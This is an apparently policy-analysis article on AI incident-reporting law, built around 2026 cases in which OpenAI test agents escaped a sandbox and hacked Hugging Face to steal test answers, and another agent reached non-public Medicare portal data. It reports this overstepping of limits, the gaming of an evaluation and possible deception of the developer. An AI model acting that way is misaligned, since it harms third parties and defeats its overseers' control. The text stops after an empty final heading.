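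## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents tested against the reporting rules

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of an Australian government agency and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, neither of which had agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July break-in five days after Hugging Face made it public, but Australia did not hear about the June break-in until September.

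### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to an environment without internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, apparently without any human telling them to. The national security law publication Lawfare first published the analysis, and LawAI, a research institute, republished it.

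| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The attack begins during OpenAI's test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected a breach by an autonomous AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model |
| 22 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen its frontier AI law |

According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Hugging Face had worked out by 16 July that an AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Its users did not learn whose agent it was until five days later.

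Some of those users were integrators, who had reason to worry because Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, and an intruder who altered one could have reached every product built on it. According to Hardwareluxx, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found that they had not affected any other models, data sets or software packages it offers to customers.

### Why California did not require a report

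California's SB 53 was the only state frontier AI law that could have applied, because the reporting duties in New York and Illinois do not begin until January 2027. California said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar conclusion in July, though with more doubt. Nobody was hurt, so the only kind of critical safety incident that could apply was a model deceiving its developer. An incident must meet every part of the definition of that kind to be reportable.

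The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, but they may simply have used every means they could find. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence that they had would strengthen the case for a report on this point.

Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the law's exception for tests designed to elicit deception. They reason that OpenAI was testing skill at an assigned hacking task and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

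The incident must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which they consider the hardest part to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and a break-in that injured nobody and cost little is far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. However, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and the agents did commit one, on a much smaller scale. Whether they could have done a billion dollars of damage to a different target is a question of fact.

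To answer that question, an official would need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had and how they behaved once they were outside that environment. OpenAI had most of that information. Arnold and Llerena object that the legal duty to report depends on information that officials would get only from the report. The developer also judges its own model, and has no duty to report if it decides the risk has not increased.

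#### What a report would have left out

A California report would not have explained much anyway, since it needs little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list questions it could have left unanswered, including how difficult the escape was, whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI, and how quickly OpenAI alerted the affected organisations. OpenAI did publish a summary voluntarily, but Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

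They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm has followed. Developers would also report other events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or cybersecurity, or revealed a failure of safety measures. A regulator could adjust the list as it learned which events matter. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about too many reports applies here, but Arnold and Llerena argue that requiring reports on a wide range of events is acceptable when each report takes little work. Developers could report many events periodically, or send a brief notice at once and follow up with details after dealing with the problem.

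They also want governments to know more about unreleased models. A developer is often the first user of its most capable model and may run it with fewer safeguards than customers get, as OpenAI did here. A law that focuses on released products would miss this period of internal use.

#### The politics of a narrower law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

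OpenAI also wants the law changed to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description. As worded, though, the request covers monitoring and stronger security, so a developer could comply with such a rule without telling the third party anything.

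Engadget calls the request a surprising reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes a smaller change, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom argued against a patchwork of state rules but did not mention SB 53.

### Why the EU may have required one

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

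OpenAI informed the AI Office, but it may not have been required to. A cautious company might report an incident that falls outside the rules, particularly because, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Whether OpenAI had a duty to report depends on the harm, the stage of development and where the damage occurred.

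#### Was the harm serious enough?

Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited, which weakens the argument that the intrusion seriously harmed property. The argument that the breach infringed fundamental rights would be stronger if the agents had obtained personal data.

The voluntary Code of Practice is easier to apply, because one of its reporting deadlines covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It would have had five days to report after learning that its models were involved, so until 26 July at the latest.

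A later case suggests that OpenAI does not treat every break-in as reportable. The Commission confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

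#### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, telling journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies concerned.

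The Commission's position is easier to defend for a model that is already on sale. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was available to European customers in July, OpenAI already had duties for that model and could hardly avoid them by also using it in a test. A developer would have a much stronger defence if the incident involved only a prototype.

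#### Does it matter where the agent ends up?

Under the official's test, the duty to report depends on the victim's connection to the EU. If the agents had escaped in the same way but attacked a company with no European business, the AI Office might have had no right to a report. A developer cannot choose where an escaped agent goes, so the duty depends partly on chance. The test also deprives the AI Office of evidence about models that Europeans use.

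In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the reporting duty had worked well, the Commission should already have had most of those answers.

### The Medicare portal

The June break-in did less damage, but news of it took far longer to reach the people affected. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

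The dates below come from documents that the government released to parliament in November, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
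| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It took almost eight weeks to notice the incident, even though it had complete control of the agent and its records. It then waited 29 days before e-mailing Services Australia. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before the e-mail, and a 15-day deadline like California's would have expired on 27 August.

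#### An incident sent as a vulnerability report

OpenAI sent its e-mail to the address Services Australia provides for members of the public who find security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and this message waited almost 36 hours. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

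This would have been good practice for an outside researcher who had found a weakness. But OpenAI's own agent had already used the weakness, so the agency had to handle an incident as well as fix the weakness. It had to check its logs for what the agent had done, and ministers had to decide how to respond to the company. Phoning Australia's cybersecurity authorities would have been more suitable.

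The government caused some of the delay. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and nine days passed between the e-mail and the first notice to the prime minister's office. The documents also show that the government was worried about publicity. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. This gave officials time to investigate, but it could have delayed a warning to other organisations with a similar weakness.

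#### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged problems with the company's protocols to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. In October, OpenAI faced questions at a parliamentary inquiry into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Until such a law exists, the companies decide whether to disclose them.

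OpenAI has said that it learned of the break-in only in August and that the access was unintentional. This may describe the break-in fairly, but it does not explain why the company said nothing for the 29 days that followed.

The laws in other countries would not have helped Australia. California's definition does not cover the break-in, because the known facts include no injury and no deception of OpenAI. The Commission's argument about effects on the EU market does not apply either, because the victim was an Australian agency. The American agencies' definition of a control incident might have covered the break-in, but the agencies published it in October and made compliance voluntary.

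It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Several local experts called for a prosecution. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not started an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

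### Australia's review and planned law

On 10 November, Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies in Australia, including a requirement to report security breaches (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026)). That same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. It has not published the review's full report, apparently for national security reasons.

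The main recommendations on incidents and liability are to

- consider mandatory reporting, within set times, of misaligned model behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents
- explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities
- consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance"
- consider a "failure to prevent" offence, for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm

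Several of these only call on the government to consider or explore an idea, so it can accept them without committing to a particular law. The offence would be the largest change. A prosecutor would only have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions, not that anyone there intended a break-in. Australia would have to decide what counts as reasonable for a model whose behaviour its developer cannot fully predict.

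The announced law is at an equally early stage. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six planned duties. No draft legislation exists yet, so much about each duty is still unspecified.

| Planned duty | Not yet defined |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls during development and deployment | Which controls |
| Identify and manage serious risks | What makes a risk serious |
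| Allow independent evaluation of models | What evaluators may see, and how the law will protect trade secrets |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Which incidents, and how fast |
| Publish safety and security frameworks | What they must contain |
| Respond to updated standards | How often the standards will change |

The government has not said which companies it will treat as frontier developers. It could define them by computing power, a model's abilities, revenue or some combination. It also has not settled the size of the penalties, the liability of directors or the starting date. Computertrends reports that the plan also includes mandatory evaluation of open models, which is not among the six duties Piper Alderman lists. The government expects to introduce the law in parliament in 2027.

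Whether the law would have covered the Medicare case will depend on how it defines an incident. Albanese called the direct effects minor, so a threshold based on serious harm, like California's, would have excluded the event that prompted the law. The review's reference to misaligned behaviour suggests a broader definition. The government would then need some way to distinguish a break-in from the many times a model merely ignores an instruction.

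The Medicare case was unusual because a report to the government would also have warned the victim. If the agent had entered a private hospital's system instead, the report would have helped the hospital only if an official passed it on. The announced duties do not include notifying the organisation whose systems an agent has entered.

### If the agent had been inside an integrator's product

OpenAI was using both agents itself, with fewer safeguards than its customers get, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent in a commercial product would break into someone's systems. Anthropic later searched more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three similar incidents, but that search has the same limitation. The OpenAI incidents are better evidence about detection and notification, which would probably be harder in a product because more companies are involved.

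Suppose a software company sells hospitals a browser-based research assistant built on a model it gets through a cloud host. A hospital in the EU asks the assistant to compare medical spending. The assistant breaks into a European health agency's website and copies unpublished figures that contain no personal data. Nobody told it to do this, and no attacker is involved.

| Who might want to know | Would anyone have to tell them? |
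|---|---|
| The health agency | Probably not under the frontier AI laws |
| The hospital | Only if its contract with the integrator says so |
| The developer | Only if its contracts with the host or the integrator say so |
| The EU's AI Office | The developer would, if it knew of the break-in and the incident was serious enough |
| The national computer emergency team, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not, because a browser-only service is usually outside that Act and nobody attacked the product |
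| California, New York and Illinois | No, unless the incident met their high thresholds |
| Other integrators that use the same model | Only if their contracts say so |

The EU's data protection rules would not require the integrator or the developer to tell the agency about the break-in, even if the figures had included patients' names. A processor must report a breach to the controller it works for, and neither company works for the agency. The agency would have its own duties to patients and regulators, but only after it had discovered the break-in.

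A developer that sells through a host such as Amazon's Bedrock might not discover a similar incident for a long time. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching its own records, and this developer would have no equivalent records to search. The integrator would have the logs, but a small company may not review them for break-ins at other organisations. If the agency noticed strange traffic, it might trace the traffic to the host's or the integrator's servers without learning which model was behind it. Hugging Face's users had to wait five days for that information, even though OpenAI was the only company responsible for the agents.

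Australia's planned law could leave the same gap. Piper Alderman notes that the announced duties are not directed at organisations that merely use AI, so the integrator might not have to report an incident it found. The developer would have to report the incident but might not know about it. Defining incidents to include events in other companies' products could help, but only if the integrator also had to tell the developer.

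## What happens after a report is filed

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use the copy to shut down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The developer would have to report this in California, and probably in the EU. What happens next would matter to integrators, because the thieves could also use the copy to look for attacks on products built on the same model.

### Who reads the report

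In the EU, the AI Office receives the report, but the developer does most of the investigating. A signatory to the Code of Practice must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The AI Office can question the developer, examine the model and demand that the developer reduce a risk, but it doesn't have to act on the report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or require that lessons be routinely shared with other developers. Officials must also protect the developer's trade secrets and other confidential information.

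California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can report in confidence, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's, so a report from an integrator could go unreviewed.

The office or the attorney general can pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The hospital and the integrators are not on the list of recipients, and they could not get the report through a public-records request because it is exempt. The exemption also covers reports from employees and the risk assessments that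 large developers file about their internal use of models.

The public gets a yearly summary instead. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymous, combined information (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025)). This would work well for an agency with thousands of reports, but California may receive only a few a year from a few developers. If only one theft of weights were reported in a year, readers might guess which developer it was. Removing enough detail to prevent that would leave little for integrators to learn from. The first summary could also be almost empty, since even the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold.

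California's law does not appear to give the office any way to check whether the developer has fixed the problem. The developer does not have to send a root cause analysis, a repair plan or any update to its first report.

New York and Illinois will start receiving reports in January 2027. The New York office that receives them is also supposed to issue annual reports. Neither state appears to require an outside investigation of a reported incident, though the annual audits in Illinois could reveal that a developer had ignored its own written procedures. The general freedom-of-information laws in both states let agencies withhold trade secrets, which could cover much of the technical detail an integrator would want.

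California may soon go further. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also recommended letting officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. That would be a much stronger follow-up than the state has now, but integrators could lose their model overnight, as they did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The legislature would have to enact these recommendations.

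### Employees who report their employer

An engineer may know about an incident that her employer has decided not to report. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose certain dangers, and covered employees who face such retaliation can sue. Private parties cannot sue over other violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so only the attorney general could sue a developer for failing to file a report.

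Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. If an employee shows in court that the company probably broke the rules, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. The court can award the employee attorneys' fees (Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*).

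The whistleblower protection in California's frontier AI law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Newsom's panel wants to add contractors and former employees. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, already cover both groups. The California law would not cover an engineer at an integrator, because her employer is not a frontier developer, though general whistleblower laws might help her.

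### What nine other industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and describes reporting systems along seven dimensions. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to California's law.

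| Dimension | Options | California |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies accountable | Some of both |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, companies, employees, third parties, governments | Developers must report and the public may; the Office of Emergency Services receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mostly safety, plus security breaches that injure someone |
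| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, optional sharing within government, a yearly summary |

The study covers harm caused by AI systems but not attacks on them, so its lessons apply more directly to an agent that breaks into a website than to the theft of a model's weights. Its cases are also American, and it does not compare the costs of reporting with the benefits.

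#### Near misses

Most safety incidents hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A law that applies only after an injury therefore misses most opportunities to learn from incidents.

Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. Researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since they did no harm. But if every forbidden action that a model attempted and a filter blocked counted as a near miss, a developer running billions of tests could produce one every few minutes. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints and other minor reports can overwhelm a reporting system, so a near-miss scheme for AI would need to define clearly which events to report.

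#### Anonymity

Individuals often don't file reports because they fear their employer or colleagues will identify them, and some fear this even when the system is anonymous. Mandatory reports from companies are mostly open or confidential, because investigators need to know whom to call. Anonymous reports are harder to follow up and may be less reliable.

For AI, it may be best to remove names when information is shared rather than when it is collected. An investigator who knew the developer's identity could ask about the affected model versions and then publish the lesson without naming the company. Integrators would still need the model's name if they had to act on the problem.

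#### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies accountable, though in theory one system could do both. Companies have a reason to say little if they expect a fine, and an agency that only wants to learn has no power to make them change. Wei and Heim propose separate systems, with regulators usually in charge of mandatory reports and agencies without enforcement powers in charge of voluntary ones.

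California only partly separates receiving reports from enforcement. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the attorney general seeks penalties, but the law lets the office share reports with other state agencies. In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports and investigates breaches of the AI Act.

When reports go to separate systems, it can also happen that no one sees all of them. In cybersecurity, 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem for pollution and railway accidents by taking all reports at one contact point and forwarding them to the right agency. A similar centre could connect the reports from five banks that use the same model.

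It would also have to hear from integrators, the companies closest to users. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If people report problems with AI products in the same way, integrators will hear about most of them first.

### One case in detail: a pilot's report

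In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountainside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but nothing required it to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

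Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too far. A controller notices, and nobody is hurt. The pilot sends NASA a report, with her name and telephone number on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may call her with questions. They then send back the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no record of who she is.

If the report reveals a continuing danger, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. NASA cannot order a correction, so even this widely admired system does not guarantee one. NASA also removes identifying details from the account and adds it to a public database for other pilots and researchers.

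The FAA might still find out about the low descent from radar records. It could then conclude that the pilot broke the rules, but it would normally waive the fine or suspension if she showed the stamped strip. To qualify, she must have

- made the mistake by accident,
- committed no crime and caused no accident,
- reported within ten days, and
- had no other violation found against her in the previous five years.

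The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. These results show that pilots trust it, but the number of reports does not measure how many crashes it prevented.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design, and NASA again ran the programme. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those left because they considered it ineffective. So a neutral operator and a promise of confidentiality are not enough to make companies join.

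Wei and Heim doubt that aviation is a good model for AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to reveal technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. A close relationship between officials and companies could also make the officials too lenient.

ASRS mainly protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. ASRS is therefore better evidence for protecting an engineer who accidentally gave a test agent access to the internet than for protecting her employer. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines, which can avoid a fine if they promptly disclose an accidental violation and correct it, and the FAA checks the correction.

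### Whether protection brings candour or shields negligence

Supporters of legal protection for reports argue that people will not report what could ruin them. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured what physicians expected to do, which may differ from what they would do. Fear of lawsuits also leads some companies to deliberately keep fewer records of incidents, which can leave them with less to report.

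The think tank IAPS proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the law protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. A company that joined for the good publicity but reported nothing would then lose money.

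Critics can point to companies that used any excuse to keep quiet. When American regulators investigated faulty cars, some manufacturers denied the defects or gave misleading answers. One later recalled its cars for a problem it had said was unrelated to safety. Leniency might have brought out such facts sooner, but it would also have rewarded companies that already knew about the danger.

There is some evidence that compulsory reporting reduces harm. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the key too. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

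Voluntary reporting in healthcare has also missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By one estimate, manufacturers that are legally required to report supply 90% of the reports in the main American database of problems with medicines and medical devices.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different people and events. Protection has worked for pilots who admitted mistakes that hurt nobody. The evidence for compulsion comes from companies that had lost customers' data or sold dangerous products. A reasonable system for AI would punish developers that hide serious harm and protect people and companies that promptly report near misses.

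The protection should have conditions like those for pilots. OpenAI waited about four weeks to report the Medicare break-in, so it would have lost any protection under a ten-day limit. The condition that the mistake was accidental would be harder to apply, because officials know what a careful pilot does but there is little agreement on how carefully a developer must confine an agent it is testing.

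Recent events in California show why developers might want legal certainty before they volunteer information. In the same week that Newsom's panel recommended more reporting, the state's attorney general, who is one of the officials who can forward incident reports, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The lawsuit gives developers another reason not to report near misses to the same government unless the law clearly limits how it can use the reports. That does not make the lawsuit wrong, because people harmed by an attack need someone to enforce the law.

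### Proposals for investigation and follow-up

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026. The right-hand column shows how each might have affected the incidents earlier that year.

| Recommendation | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | The state could have learned of a break-in that injured nobody |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not have argued that its agents were only under test |
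| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | An outsider could have established why the agents escaped |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face might not have waited five days to learn whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could count on records like those that revealed the Medicare break-in |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | Developers might have come forward sooner |
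| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Someone other than OpenAI would have confirmed the repairs |

The last recommendation fills the largest gap in the present rules, which is that a developer could send a perfect report on time without fixing the cause. A duty to keep data would also have to cover cloud hosts and integrators, since they may have the only logs.

A public agency or a private auditor could carry out independent investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport crashes to find their causes, but cannot punish anyone. Companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to the findings. CSET proposed a similar agency for AI in 2024. A private auditor could start sooner, but the developer would normally choose and pay it. At a California Senate hearing in October, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that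 evaluates models, said that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself.

A safe harbour has the least certain effect of the proposals, so GovAI is sensible to call for a pilot. Officials could see whether developers report more events, and whether the reports contain facts that investigators would not have found anyway. If developers filed more reports, but only about trivial mistakes, the protection would have achieved little.

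In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, published its advice on carrying out California's law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) accept that frontier developers have much of the expertise, so they would let the companies design their own safety practices and give the government the means to check the results. They want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models.

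They also advise the state to think early about how to triage incident information, because its first choices will shape the system for years. To triage usefully, the state would separate thefts that are still dangerous from those whose effects are over, and consider whether other developers or integrators need to know. One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will make these choices. Others who worked on the paper have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which file the incident reports.

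### What developers tell each other

Developers can also warn each other without going through a government. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
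- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including information about likely attackers
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing weapons or attacking computers

The Forum set up legal safeguards to address trade secrets and competition law, which usually discourages rivals from exchanging sensitive information. It says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies but does not describe them. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute judged that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear.

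The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from mandatory reporting. If telling a competitor about a weakness could trigger a duty to tell a regulator, a company might tell neither. That is a good reason not to make every shared warning reportable, but it would not justify excusing a developer from reporting a serious incident because it had already told its competitors.

Integrators do not take part in the Forum as a group. Some of the largest downstream companies do take part, since Microsoft builds other companies' models into its products, and Amazon and Microsoft host them. But a small firm with an e-mail assistant does not, and the Forum's expansion plans mention other frontier developers and governments, not integrators.

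The agreement also limits how members may use the information. The permitted uses listed include improving their safeguards, testing models and finding weaknesses in their own systems, but not warning customers. If Anthropic told OpenAI about a hidden instruction that worked on both companies' models, OpenAI could clearly use the warning to protect its own service. It is less clear whether OpenAI could tell an integrator to switch off a vulnerable feature before the repair was ready.

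## Dividing duties and liability between developer, integrator and cloud host

When an e-mail assistant destroys a customer's files, the developer, the integrator and the cloud host may each have been able to prevent it. The law can make one of them responsible, or hold several liable and let them divide the damages. Regulators can also supervise the suppliers directly, before anything goes wrong.

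### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

A common approach in law and economics gives the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, as long as prevention costs less than the expected harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". A company that is liable for harm will spend money on prevention whenever that costs less than paying for the harm, so the total cost of harm and prevention is lowest when the cheapest cost avoider is liable. If contracts were easy to negotiate, the companies could reassign a badly placed duty themselves, but a small integrator usually has to accept a frontier developer's standard terms.

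#### A flaw in the model

Suppose a model follows instructions hidden in incoming email. The developer could greatly reduce the problem for €2 million by adding a filter and retraining the model, or 5,000 integrators could each protect their own product for €1,000, a total of €5 million. The developer should carry the duty in this case because its fix costs less overall.

But perhaps only 400 of those products can send or delete anything. Restricting them would cost €400,000, so it is cheaper for the integrators to act, provided they know about the flaw. The developer can tell them for almost nothing. The cheapest arrangement is therefore for the developer to warn everyone and for the 400 exposed integrators to restrict their products. A rule that assigns responsibility to a single company would not divide the duties this way.

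#### Excessive permissions

An integrator might let its assistant delete mail without asking the user, although the assistant only needs to draft replies. The integrator can correct this by changing a setting, but the developer may not know about the setting, especially if it sells the model through a cloud host. The duty to correct it therefore belongs with the integrator.

This changes if many integrators make the same mistake because the developer's sample code includes the permission. The developer could correct the sample once, which would take less work than thousands of separate corrections. Makers of phone operating systems similarly require every app to get the user's permission before reading their contacts, though each app's maker still decides which permissions to request.

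#### A breach at the cloud host

On a service such as Bedrock, even the developer has no access to the host's servers, so the host is usually the only company that could stop attackers from breaking into them. OpenAI's policy chief for Europe told a British parliamentary committee that the company does not always control its models when someone else offers them, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. A duty to switch off a dangerous model would therefore have to cover hosts too.

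The integrator's settings and the developer's terms help determine what the cloud host stores, and therefore how much attackers can steal from it. If thieves took prompts that Anthropic required Amazon to keep for up to 30 days, Anthropic could not have prevented the break-in, but its requirement would have made the loss larger. Anthropic should arguably have to show that it needs the full 30 days.

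The three cases also show why it is hard to tell in advance who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It can depend on how many products are exposed, who knew about the flaw and what the sample code recommended. Always holding the developer liable would give integrators less reason to limit permissions, while always holding the integrator liable could let a developer leave a flaw in place that it could have fixed for everyone.

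### Liability for defective products in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. EU countries had until that day to write it into national law, so courts have not yet had time to settle how it applies to AI models. An app already on sale before then probably stays under the previous directive, from 1985, until an update substantially modifies it.

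#### Who is liable

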